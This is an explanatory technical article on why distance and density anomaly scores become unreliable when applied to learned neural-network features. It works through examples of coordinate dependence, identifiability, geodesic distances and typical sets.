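# Why learned neural representations make distances and probability densities hard to use for anomaly detection

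## Anomaly scores and learned features: the background

Anomaly detection is the search for observations that do not fit the pattern of normal data, such as a fraudulent payment or a cracked part on an assembly line. Examples of anomalies are usually scarce, so most methods learn what normal data look like and give each new observation an anomaly score, a number that rises as the observation departs from normal. The detector flags observations whose scores exceed a threshold. These methods are old and work well on tables of measurements. For images, engineers often compute the score from numbers that a neural network has learned to extract, and the same formulas are much less reliable on those numbers.

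The iris data set is a favourable example of the older setting. Ronald Fisher published it in 1936, with measurements of 150 flowers, fifty from each of the species setosa, versicolor and virginica. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) plots two of the measurements, sepal length and petal length, and supposes that the training data held only versicolor and virginica. A setosa flower is then easy to detect, because the longest setosa petal in the data is 1.9 cm and the shortest petal of the other two species is 3.0 cm. Virginica would be harder to detect if it were the species missing from training. Of its 50 flowers, 34 have longer petals than any setosa or versicolor, while the other 16 fall within versicolor's range. A detector using only the two measurements would still catch most virginica flowers.

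### What counts as an anomaly

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as a point x at which the probability density of normal data, p(x), is below some threshold. Dietterich's lecture *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2021) instead defines it as a point generated by a different process from the one that generates the normal data.

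These definitions often, but not always, pick out the same points. Ruff and colleagues use the example of a detector that treats cats as normal. A LaPerm is a cat, but it lies where the density is low because the breed is rare. A dog comes from outside the normal process, but one with the right fur can be closer to some cat, pixel by pixel, than various cats are to one another. Searching for low density therefore finds inputs from outside the normal process only if they fall where normal data are rare. Ruff and colleagues note that some standard methods implicitly assume that they do, by treating anomalies as if they were spread evenly over the whole space.

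For classifiers, the foreign inputs of most interest are novel categories and out-of-distribution inputs. A novel category is a class of object absent from the training labels. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the training data, while an in-distribution input comes from the same one. The terms overlap, but researchers test for them differently. In Dietterich's example of a novel-category test, a network trains on the handwritten digits 1 to 5 and is then tested on all ten digits. In the OOD version, it trains on digits and is then tested on pictures of clothing from another data set. Dietterich considers the OOD test easier because separate data sets differ in their overall image statistics, and less realistic because a machine that reads postal codes is unlikely to receive pictures of shirts.

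Dietterich's example of a realistic problem is a system that judges the health of streams from the insects in them. It recognised 54 classes with about 90% accuracy, but the United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insect, and field samples also contain leaves and pebbles. In 2011 a simple estimate put the error rate for telling novel classes from the 54 known ones at 20%, which was too high for the classifier to be usable.

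A change of class also differs from a change of appearance. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses "semantic shift" for a change in the distribution of labels, such as when new classes appear, and "covariate shift" for a change in the inputs alone, such as a new style of picture. Noise and a different camera also cause covariate shift. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from driving. A kangaroo is a new class for a system trained only on city traffic, whereas a change in light or weather alters how familiar objects look.

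Whether a detector should flag the familiar object in bad weather depends on the purpose of the system, which no formula applied to x can determine. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, counts a blurry dog as in-distribution because a good classifier should still recognise a dog. Yang and colleagues accept that reasoning for most uses but make an exception for high-risk ones such as medical imaging, where a cautious system might reject anything unlike its training data.

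Researchers also grade OOD data by difficulty. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Zhang and colleagues use photographs of other objects as near OOD data and images of digits, textures and scenery as far OOD data. For ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand classes, they found that they could no longer clearly separate near from far by meaning, so they sorted the test sets by how well existing detectors did on them. *COOkeD* (2025) uses the type of shift instead, calling OOD data near if they differ from the training data only in class and far if they also differ in appearance.

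According to *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), detectors meant to find new classes had mostly relied on changes in appearance, and they did much worse when the test included known classes that looked different. Doing well at telling photographs from digits is therefore weak evidence that a detector can recognise a new kind of animal.

### Distance and density scores

Suppose that each observation is a list of numbers, x. The nearest-neighbour score is the Euclidean distance from x to x₍ₖ₎, the k-th closest training point:

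rₖ(x) = ‖x − x₍ₖ₎‖

The first setosa flower in Fisher's table has a sepal of 5.1 cm and a petal of 1.4 cm. Its closest neighbour among versicolor and virginica has a sepal of the same length and a petal of 3.0 cm, so r₁ is 1.6. The virginica flower with the longest sepal, 7.9 cm, is only 0.36 from its closest neighbour.

The squared Mahalanobis distance compares x with the mean μ of the training data and allows for how the data spread:

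d²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each variable varies and how the variables vary together. Multiplying by its inverse makes a deviation count less in directions where normal data vary widely. Versicolor flowers with long sepals tend to have long petals, so a flower with longer sepals and petals than average gets a lower score than one with longer sepals and shorter petals, if the deviations are the same size. With the mean and covariance of the fifty versicolor flowers, d² averages about 2 for versicolor and is about 57 for the setosa flower. When the training data contain several classes, the usual score is the distance to the nearest class mean.

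The third score is the negative log density:

s(x) = −log p(x)

Density is probability per unit of volume at a point, and a detector has to estimate it from the training data. One way is to fit a Gaussian, the bell curve in several dimensions. Then s(x) equals ½d²(x) plus a constant, so it ranks observations exactly as the Mahalanobis distance does. Kernel density estimation instead places a small bump on every training point and averages the bumps, which allows clusters of any shape.

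None of these scores requires examples of anomalies, and neither does setting a threshold. For instance, *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets the threshold for the nearest-neighbour score at the n(1 − α)-th smallest of the scores of n reference points, so roughly a fraction α of normal inputs will raise a false alarm.

All of them need suitable variables. Suppose someone records the same irises with sepals in millimetres and petals in centimetres. The novel setosa flower still lies 1.6 from its closest neighbour, but the long-sepalled virginica, an ordinary flower, now lies 2.0 from its own and so gets a higher anomaly score. Ruff and colleagues warn more generally that variables with a wide range of values, and irrelevant ones, can dominate a distance and hide the anomalies.

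Changing the units of measurement does not affect the Mahalanobis distance, because Σ rescales with the variables, but adding irrelevant variables does. A thousand irrelevant Gaussian variables would add about 1,000 to every flower's d², give or take 45, making the setosa flower's lead of 55 hard to distinguish from random variation. Dietterich points out that the amount of data a kernel density estimate needs for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of variables. Distances also become more alike as variables are added. The outer tenth of a ball's radius holds 19% of its area in two dimensions and 99.997% of its volume in a hundred, so if points are spread evenly through a hundred-dimensional ball, nearly all of them lie about equally far from its centre.

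Simple scores work well when the variables are well chosen. Dietterich reports a comparison of eight leading detectors on 11,888 benchmark data sets, which Andrew Emmott and colleagues built from 19 public data sets. Nearest-neighbour distance was one of the two best methods. Distance also works on the iris data, largely because the botanist Edgar Anderson collected the data to study how flower form varies among related species, and petal length is included because it bears on that question. Closeness in the table means similarity between flowers because someone who knew flowers chose what to measure, and the formulas rely on that choice.

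### From measurements to learned features

An image has no such table, only pixels, and closeness in pixels is a poor guide to similarity in content, as in the example of the dog and the cats. A neural network can compute features to use instead. Dietterich's lecture includes a network trained on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. Each image x has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, which makes 3,072 numbers. The network's encoder, E, turns them into a shorter list of 384 numbers, z = E(x). These are the features, and together they form the network's representation of the image. Features usually come from the penultimate layer, just before the outputs.

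The rest of the classifier is simple. For each class k the network has a list of weights wₖ, one per feature, and computes a logit, the raw score for that class, as a weighted sum:

ℓₖ = wₖᵀz

The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p(k | x) = exp(ℓₖ) / (exp(ℓ₁) + … + exp(ℓ₆))

For example, with three classes and logits of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Training compares these with the true label using a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The loss is 0.17 if the first class is correct and 3.17 if the third is. An algorithm adjusts the encoder and the weights together, in many small steps, to lower the average loss over the training images.

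The loss depends on the features z only through their weighted sums, and it contains no term for the distance between two images. If we multiply one feature by ten and divide its weights by ten, every logit and probability stays the same, but differences in that feature become ten times as large, which changes the Euclidean distances between images. This is like the earlier change from centimetres to millimetres, except that nobody chose the original unit, what each axis should measure, or how far apart a cat and a truck should lie. Common training practices, such as penalising large weights, do favour some scales over others, but not because those scales reflect how alike two images are.

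Classification and anomaly detection also require different information. A classifier models p(y | x), the probability of each label given the image. Dietterich observes that an anomaly detector needs p(x), or the density of the images within each class, and that features sufficient for classification may be insufficient for anomaly detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical network trained only to tell cars from trucks. This training doesn't require the network to learn how dogs differ from either, so if a dog shares the features that mark a truck, the network may confidently label it a truck.

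Many detectors nevertheless extract features with a network and then apply a separate scoring formula to them. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection* (Pang, Shen and colleagues, 2020) points out that this approach assumes the features preserve the information that separates anomalies from normal data. Anyone can check that assumption for the irises by looking at the plot, but with 384 learned features and anomalies nobody has seen yet, it has to be made without such a check and may be wrong.

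### Measuring a detector

Experiments on this subject often report AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random anomaly gets a more anomalous score than a random normal input. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as normal when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs, so lower is better.

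Suppose that twenty normal images have anomaly scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and that four anomalies score 10.5, 18.5, 25 and 30. The anomalies outscore 10, 18, 20 and 20 normal images respectively. The anomaly therefore has the higher score in 68 of the 80 possible pairs of an anomaly and a normal image, which gives an AUROC of 0.85. To accept 95% of the normal images, the detector must accept every score up to 19. It then also accepts two of the four anomalies, so FPR95 is 50%. If all four anomalies had scored 17.5 instead, each would outscore 17 normal images and the AUROC would still be 0.85, but the detector would accept every anomaly and FPR95 would be 100%. A detector with a respectable AUROC can therefore be useless at the setting an operator needs.

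Papers also define FPR95 in two ways. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) uses the definition above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positive class, so they report the share of normal inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones. For the four anomalies at 17.5, their definition gives 15% instead of 100%.

### Why a score can fail on learned features

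A poor AUROC on learned features can have several causes, which call for different remedies. One possible cause is that training does not determine the distances. It does not fix the scale of the features, so two networks that classify equally well can differ in which of two images lies farther from the data.

Densities also depend on the coordinates. The Gaussian fitted to versicolor peaks at about 1 per square centimetre, which is 0.01 per square millimetre. This change of units shifts every score by the same amount, so their order stays the same. But a network can stretch some regions of the space more than others, which can reverse the order of two densities.

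The features may also lack information needed to detect an anomaly. If the encoder maps a dog and a cat to the same features, no score computed from those features can tell them apart.

The statistical model may fit badly even when the features do capture the difference. A Gaussian describes each class by a mean and a covariance matrix. For 384 features, that matrix has 73,920 separate entries to estimate. Training a classifier also doesn't ensure that the features form the single ellipsoidal cloud that a Gaussian assumes.

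## Why distances differ between networks that classify equally well

Rescaling one feature and its weights is a special case of a more general freedom. Write a classifier's logits as Wz, where W is a matrix with one row of weights per class. Take any invertible matrix A, replace the features z by Az, and replace the weights W by WA⁻¹. The new logits are

(WA⁻¹)(Az) = Wz

so every logit, probability and loss is the same as before. The distance between two inputs, however, changes from ‖z₁ − z₂‖ to ‖A(z₁ − z₂)‖.

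Suppose there are two features, a query at (0, 0), and training points at P = (1, 0) and Q = (0, 2). P is the nearest neighbour, at a distance of 1. Multiplying the first feature by ten, with A = diag(10, 1), moves P to (10, 0) and leaves Q in place, so Q becomes the nearest neighbour. The logits stay the same if each class's first weight is divided by ten. For example, a class with weights (3, 1) gives P a logit of 3 before the change, and with weights (0.3, 1) it still gives 0.3 × 10 = 3. If (0, 0) is instead the only training point and P and Q are new inputs, the same change reverses which of them looks more anomalous. Both versions give the same answer on every possible input, so no amount of labelled data can provide a reason to prefer one.

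Whether a real network could end up with the second version depends on its architecture. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which matrices a network can absorb for several activation functions, the nonlinear steps between layers. The common ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so multiplying all the weights and the constant that feed a ReLU unit by ten multiplies its output by ten. An ordinary ReLU network can therefore apply diag(10, 1). It can also reorder its features, but it can't apply an arbitrary rotation. A layer without an activation function allows any invertible matrix.

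In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) inserted such matrices into trained networks and adjusted the output weights to compensate. In a small CIFAR-10 network, every prediction stayed the same. When the matrix stretched one direction twenty times as much as another, about 37% of the images got a different nearest neighbour, measured by the angle between feature vectors. Cain chose the matrices by hand, so the result shows how much distances could change, and they may differ less between ordinary training runs.

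Penalising large weights removes some of the freedom to rescale features. If the weights into a ReLU unit have length a and the weights out of it have length b, multiplying the feature by c and dividing the outgoing weights by c to compensate changes their penalty from a² + b² to c²a² + b²/c². The penalty is smallest when the two terms are equal, which fixes the feature's scale, but that scale doesn't reflect how alike two images are.

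### What the Mahalanobis distance withstands

The Mahalanobis distance is immune not only to changes of units but to any invertible matrix. When the features become Az, their mean becomes Aμ and their covariance becomes AΣAᵀ, so the squared distance is

(Az − Aμ)ᵀ (AΣAᵀ)⁻¹ (Az − Aμ) = (z − μ)ᵀ Aᵀ(Aᵀ)⁻¹ Σ⁻¹ A⁻¹A (z − μ) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Suppose that the training data have mean (0, 0) and that the two features are uncorrelated, each with variance 1. The squared distances of P and Q are then 1 and 4. After the change, the first feature has variance 100, and the squared distances are still 10²/100 = 1 and 2²/1 = 4.

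Cain suggests whitening as a standard choice of coordinates. Whitening rescales the features so that they have variance 1 in every direction, which makes Euclidean distance equal to Mahalanobis distance on the original features. This removes the ambiguity by assuming that all directions of variation matter equally. In Cain's network for handwritten digits, the variances ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening stretches the narrowest direction about 49 times as much as the widest. If the narrowest direction holds mostly noise, whitening gives that noise too much weight in the distance.

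The invariance also fails if the change is not linear. For example, if one feature has training values of −1, 0 and 1, two new inputs at −3 and 2 have squared Mahalanobis distances of 13.5 and 6, so the first looks more anomalous. Replacing the feature with its exponential loses no information, because the exponential is invertible. But the distances become about 1.7 and 37, and the second input looks far more anomalous.

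Applying an exponential to a feature would change the logits if the classifier used that feature, because a linear output layer cannot undo an exponential. But the logits may not depend on most of the feature space. The CIFAR-10 network in Dietterich's lecture has 384 features and six classes. With one row of weights per class, its logits depend on at most six independent directions. The features could change in any way, linear or not, along the remaining directions, of which there are at least 378, without affecting the logits. The Mahalanobis distance also depends on those directions.

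### How much retraining changes

A quantity is identifiable if the data and the class of models determine it uniquely, so that retraining gives the same answer. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proves that, for a broad family of models, two models with identical outputs have features that differ only by an invertible matrix. The proof assumes that the features and the output weights vary in every direction of the feature space, which for a classifier requires more classes than features. A network with six classes and 384 features cannot meet this condition, but a language model such as GPT-2 can, because it has about 50,000 possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) and at most thousands of features.

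Even when the condition holds, the guarantee applies only if the outputs match exactly. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that two classifiers can make almost identical predictions from features that are not linear transformations of each other. Their construction keeps each input's features close to the weight vector of its class but rearranges the classes in feature space. As they increased the length of the weight vectors from 3 to 18, the average divergence between the two sets of predictions fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. But a measure of linear agreement between the features, which is 1 for a perfect match, never rose above 0.001.

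Something similar happened in real training on CIFAR-10. Two networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but one placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. The linear agreement between their representations was 0.55. Each network had only two features, very few for ten classes. In tests on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar features.

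Larger networks often agree more closely than the theory requires. *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (Yu, Inal and colleagues, 2025) cites many studies in which a simple map, often just a rotation, aligned the features of separately trained networks. Rotations preserve Euclidean distances, so on familiar data, distances usually differ less between networks than the algebra allows.

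Networks that agree on familiar data can still disagree on unfamiliar inputs. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained ImageNet classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Five of them had accuracies between 74.25% and 74.46%, but the FPR95 of RankFeat, a detector that removes the dominant component of the features, ranged from 46.58% to 84.70% across five such networks. The largest softmax probability, a score computed from the outputs alone, varied much less, with an FPR95 between 56% and 61% on one of the OOD data sets.

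RankFeat is not a distance, and these networks did not make identical predictions, so rescaling cannot explain the whole spread. For text classifiers, *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022) reports that Mahalanobis scores also vary between checkpoints (saved versions) of the same model. Evidently, a detector can be unstable even if invertible linear transformations of the features leave its scores unchanged.

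### Cosine similarity

Many engineers compare learned features by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It depends only on the angle between the vectors, and rescaling one feature changes angles as well as distances. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. Multiplying the first feature by ten turns them into (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a cosine similarity of about 0.98.

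Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, derived how arbitrary the result can be in a linear model for recommending items to users. The model learns a vector for each user and each item, and predicts a user's interest in an item from their dot product. Let U and V be the matrices of user and item vectors, and let D be any invertible diagonal matrix. Then

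(UD)(VD⁻¹)ᵀ = UVᵀ

and the predictions do not depend on D, although the cosine between two items does. One common training objective penalises only the size of the product, so it cannot favour one D over another. When the model has as many features as items, one choice of D makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero, so each item is similar only to itself. In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, three reasonable choices of D produced very different patterns of similarity from the same trained model.

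A second common objective penalises the user and item vectors separately. Its solution is unique up to a rotation, which does not affect cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether this solution is also the most meaningful. Their derivation covers only linear models, but they expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems because different layers are often regularised in different ways.

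Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the derivation but attributes the problem to the training objective. If training forces every item vector to have length 1, rescaling the features would generally break that constraint, so D can no longer be chosen freely. Normalising the vectors after training does not help, because the arbitrary scales have already changed their directions. For vectors of length 1, half the squared Euclidean distance equals one minus the cosine, so both measures rank neighbours identically.

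Bouhsine's proof also requires the items to be varied enough. If every item vector is (±0.71, ±0.71), stretching one axis and shrinking the other by the right amounts keeps all the lengths at 1 but changes the angles. With varied items the argument holds, and it is a reason to prefer methods that normalise during training, as many self-supervised ones do. Some of those methods can also recover the variables behind the data up to a rotation, under conditions that a later section covers. Even when the constraint on length makes the angles unique, it does not ensure that they measure similarity well.

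### Measuring along the learned surface

Steck and colleagues also suggest mapping the learned vectors back to the original data space and comparing them there. *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models* (Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues, 2025) develops a related idea for generative models. Such a model draws a short list of latent variables z from a distribution, and a decoder network f turns them into a data point f(z), such as an image, usually with some noise added.

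The latent variables are even less constrained than a classifier's features. Let h be a smooth invertible function with a smooth inverse. If the model draws h(z) instead of z and uses the decoder f∘h⁻¹, which first undoes h, it produces exactly the same data. Here h is called an indeterminacy transformation. In probabilistic principal component analysis, which has a linear decoder and Gaussian latent variables, h can only be a rotation. With a flexible decoder, h can bend and stretch the latent space unevenly.

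Two latent spaces of this kind are like two maps of the Earth. Distances in centimetres on the paper differ from map to map, but the distance along the ground does not. The decoder plays the part of the ground, because it spreads the latent space out as a curved surface within the space of all possible data points. A tiny step dz in latent space moves the output by J(z)dz, where J(z) is the matrix of the decoder's derivatives. The squared length of that movement is

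dzᵀ G(z) dz, with G(z) = J(z)ᵀJ(z)

The matrix G(z) is the pullback metric. It gives the local scale of the map at each point and in each direction. Adding up the lengths of the tiny steps gives the length of a path, and the geodesic distance between two latent points is the length of the shortest path between them:

d(z₁, z₂) = min over paths γ of ∫ √( γ′(t)ᵀ G(γ(t)) γ′(t) ) dt

For example, suppose the decoder maps a single latent variable to a circle of radius 1, with f(z) = (cos z, sin z), and take three points at z = 1, 2 and 3. A second model uses u = z² as its latent variable, which puts the same points at 1, 4 and 9. The middle point, which is halfway between the others in the first model, is closer to the first point in the second. In the second model G(u) = 1/(4u), so the geodesic distance from 1 to 4 is the integral of 1/(2√u), which is √4 − √1 = 1. The distance from 4 to 9 is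 also 1, so both geodesic distances match those in the first model.

The general proof uses the same reasoning. If two models generate the same distribution of data, a function maps each latent point of one model to the matching point of the other. This function also maps each path to a path with the same decoded image and therefore the same length, so the shortest paths between matching points have the same length too. The proof assumes that the latent space is closed and bounded, that the decoder maps different latent points to different outputs, that its derivative is never zero in any direction, and that both decoders cover the same surface.

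Euclidean distance in the latent space agrees with geodesic distance, up to a choice of units, only if G(z) is the same everywhere. This requires a surface with no intrinsic curvature. A rolled-up sheet of paper meets this condition because it can be unrolled without stretching, but a globe does not, so every flat map of the Earth distorts some distances. Syrota and colleagues conclude that Euclidean latent distances are identifiable only if the model learns a flat surface, and ordinary training does not ensure that.

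### The retraining test

To test whether geodesic distances are more stable in practice, they trained 30 models from different random seeds and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each. For each pair, they computed the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation across the 30 models divided by the mean. They did this for three classes of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with two latent variables and a decoder that satisfied all the assumptions. They repeated it for CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, with 64 latent variables and a decoder that might map different latent points to the same image.

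Geodesic distances varied less on both data sets, with t-statistics of −8.64 for MNIST and −22.33 for CelebA. The p-value was 1.00 in both cases. The null hypothesis is usually that the hoped-for effect is absent, so a small p-value supports the researchers. Here the null hypothesis was the hoped-for result, that geodesic distances vary less, so a p-value of 1.00 means that the data gave no reason to reject it.

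Failing to reject a hypothesis is weak support for it. The t-statistics are better evidence, since under the usual null hypothesis the same values would give p-values far below 0.001. That calculation treats the 100 pairs as independent, although they all come from the same 30 models. Still, the gap is large enough that the direction of the result is hardly in doubt.

An anomaly detector needs more than steady distances. Syrota and colleagues point out that a distance that is always 1 between different points and 0 otherwise is perfectly identifiable but nearly useless. Their experiment did not include anomalies, so it doesn't show whether geodesic distance detects them any better.

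### Costs and limits

Computing geodesic distance takes a lot of computation. For each pair of points, Syrota and colleagues adjust a flexible curve between them step by step until its decoded length stops shrinking. They use eight decoders at once to account for uncertainty about the surface. An exact nearest-neighbour search over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would need 50,000 of these optimizations for every new image.

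Yu and colleagues avoid the optimization by drawing a straight line between two latent points, decoding it, and measuring the length of the resulting curve. On 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, this gave almost exactly the same ranking of pairs as the optimized values, with rank correlations of about 0.99 or higher. But they warn that the shortcut can become less accurate where the surface curves sharply, typically far from the training data, where anomalies are likely to lie.

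The pullback metric also requires a choice of how to measure distance between inputs. Syrota and colleagues argue that most data come with units, which make this choice easier, and that the method applies the chosen distance only to tiny steps along the surface. The choice is harder for pixels. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) observes that pixel-by-pixel distance matches human perception poorly and is very sensitive to changes people cannot see, and that the pullback metric inherits both faults.

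The assumption that no two latent points share an output holds for some generative models, such as normalizing flows, which consist of invertible steps. It may not hold for a variational autoencoder, the type of model in the CelebA test, so the theorem does not guarantee the good result there. The theorem also covers only inputs that lie on the learned surface. An anomalous image may lie far from the surface, and a distance measured along the surface does not include how far away the image is.

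Ordinary classifiers have no decoder to turn features back into images. Yu and colleagues instead train a small output network on top of existing features and pull the metric back from its outputs. One version uses Euclidean distance between logits, which does not depend on how the features are scaled. But a path along which the logits stay constant has length zero, so the distance between two inputs is zero if they differ only in ways the classifier ignores.

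Their experiments show how much this can lose. They described each image by its distances to a set of reference images, then tried to find the same image in a different network's features. A score of 1 means that the right image always came first. On CIFAR-10, distances from the logits scored 0.047 and plain cosine similarity scored 0.129. A third method, which used an output network trained to tell every training image from every other, scored 0.387. However, the logit distances were the best of the three for carrying class labels from one network to another, with an average accuracy of 95.5%.

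## Why a probability density depends on its coordinates

A density score depends on the coordinates for much the same reason that a distance does. Density is probability per unit of volume, and changing the coordinates changes volumes. A change of units does not affect the ranking of the irises, but a nonlinear change of coordinates can reverse a ranking.

Suppose that z = f(x), where f is smooth and invertible. A tiny region around x keeps its probability, but its volume grows or shrinks by the factor |det J(x)|, where J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of f's derivatives at x. Dividing the same probability by the new volume gives the change-of-variables formula, in which p′ is the density in the new coordinates:

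p′(f(x)) = p(x) / |det J(x)|

If f is linear, the determinant is the same everywhere, so the ranking does not change. With a single variable, the determinant is the ordinary derivative.

For example, let x lie between 0 and 1 with density 2x. The density is 1.8 at x = 0.9 and 0.2 at x = 0.1, so 0.1 looks more anomalous. Now let z = x⁴. The derivative is 4x³, so the density of z is 2x/(4x³) = 1/(2x²), which is about 0.62 at x = 0.9 and 50 at x = 0.1. The ranking has reversed because the change of coordinates alters the widths of intervals but not their probabilities. The interval from x = 0.09 to x = 0.11 holds 0.4% of the probability in either coordinate, but it is 0.02 wide in x and only about 0.00008 wide in z. A detector that flags the 5% of data with the lowest density would flag x below 0.22 if it used the density of x and x above 0.97 if it used the density of z, so no input would be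 flagged in both cases.

Ordinary data processing can have a similar effect. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues, 2022) studied simulated particle collisions described by the masses of two jets, which are sprays of particles. Physicists often take the logarithm of such masses because they span a wide range. This multiplies the density of each event by the product of its two masses, which makes events with heavy jets look more normal. The paper used a normalizing flow to estimate the densities and selected the 1% most anomalous events in each set of coordinates. The two selections agreed on only about 20% of events. The true densities are unknown, so errors in the estimates may explain part of the disagreement.

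### The invariance principle

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) bases a general argument on the change-of-variables formula. In classification, an invertible transformation of a photograph preserves its information, and the label belongs to the object photographed. With unlimited data and a flexible enough classifier, the transformation therefore should not affect the answer. The paper proposes the same principle for anomaly detection, that given infinite data and capacity, a method's result should not change under any continuous invertible reparametrization. Because the principle assumes infinite data, the argument applies even to a detector that uses the exact density p(x).

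Density scores violate this principle. In the example above, the coordinate u = x² has density 2x/2x = 1 everywhere, so no threshold on density can separate one point from another. The Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement makes a density uniform in several dimensions by replacing the first variable with its cumulative probability, and each later variable with its cumulative probability given the variables before it. If the original density is positive throughout a convex region, the new variables are uniformly distributed over the unit cube.

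Le Lan and Dinh's Proposition 1 goes further. Take any continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number. There is an invertible change of coordinates after which the density of every point equals its score. The proof leaves all the variables alone except the last, x_D, and replaces that one by

z_D = ∫₀^x_D p(x₁, …, x_D₋₁, t) / s(x₁, …, x_D₋₁, t) dt

The derivative of z_D with respect to x_D is p(x)/s(x). Because the other variables stay the same, this is also the Jacobian determinant. The new density is therefore p(x) divided by p(x)/s(x), which is s(x). If p(x) = 2x and s(x) = 1/(2x²), the new coordinate is the integral of 4t³ from 0 to x, which is the x⁴ of the earlier example. The score does not have to integrate to 1, since the new space grows or shrinks to compensate.

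Someone could use this construction to make a detector fail deliberately. Le Lan and Dinh choose a ball of normal inputs that holds less than half the probability, and set s to 0.1 inside it and 1 outside, with a smooth boundary. A density threshold in the new coordinates then flags exactly the normal inputs in the ball as anomalies.

One might hope to prevent this by fixing the distribution of the features in advance. Variational autoencoders and normalizing flows, for instance, usually aim for a standard Gaussian. Proposition 2 rules this out when there are at least two dimensions. For any two points, some continuous invertible map swaps them and leaves the overall distribution exactly as it was. The proof has four steps:

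1. Map the data to the uniform cube.
2. Stretch the cube so that a ball centred midway between the two points contains both and fits inside.
3. Rotate the ball's contents by an angle that depends on the distance from its centre. The angle is 180° at the distance of the two points, which swaps them, and falls to zero at the ball's surface, so nothing tears. The rotation preserves volume, so the data stay uniform.
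4. Undo the first two steps.

In a two-dimensional standard Gaussian, the centre has density 0.16 and the point (4, 0) has density 0.00005. A change of coordinates can swap these two points while the data still follow a standard Gaussian. The input that was at the centre is then at (4, 0), where the density is low. Knowing the distribution of the features is therefore not enough to determine which inputs have low density.

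Le Lan and Dinh also give an example with no adversarial change of coordinates. They draw 15,625 pixels, each with three colour values, and arrange them as a square image. White pixels are uniform over a cube of volume 1, and near-black pixels over a cube of volume 1,000. One pixel in 10,000 is a particular dark grey, also uniform over a cube of volume 1. If white makes up 1/1001 of the remaining pixels, white and near-black both have a density of about 0.001, while the grey has a density of 0.0001. (The article prints the white share as 1001⁻³, a slip, since white would then have a density of about 10⁻⁹ and would be flagged first.) The image is almost black with about 16 white pixels. Most people would pick out the white pixels as the anomalies, but a density threshold selects the grey ones. This example is less persuasive than the propositions because grey is also rarer than white, with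 only one or two pixels expected, so selecting it is defensible.

### Typical sets

In many dimensions, the point of highest density can be unlike anything in the data. Nearly all draws from a D-dimensional standard Gaussian lie about √D from the centre, a result known as the Gaussian annulus theorem. With 384 dimensions, √D is about 19.6, and about 95% of draws lie at distances between 18.2 and 21.0. The density at the centre is about 10⁸³ times the density at a distance of 19.6, but so little volume lies near the centre that draws almost never land there.

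For this reason, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) proposes checking whether an input belongs to the typical set instead of whether its density is high. The typical set contains the inputs whose negative log density is close to its average, the entropy H. For a single input, the condition is

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

where ε sets the tolerance. For a standard Gaussian, this amounts to checking that ‖x‖² is within 2ε of D, so the test rejects the centre as well as points that are too far out.

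The typicality test still uses p(x), so it also depends on the coordinates. On the uniform cube, −log p(x) and H are both zero, so every input passes, however small ε is. The map in Proposition 2 swaps the densities of two points and leaves H unchanged, so it can make a typical point fail the test and an atypical point pass. Even the conflict between high density and typicality depends on the coordinates. If we describe the Gaussian by distance from the centre and a set of angles, the density is zero at the centre and peaks at a distance of √(D − 1), near which most of the data lie.

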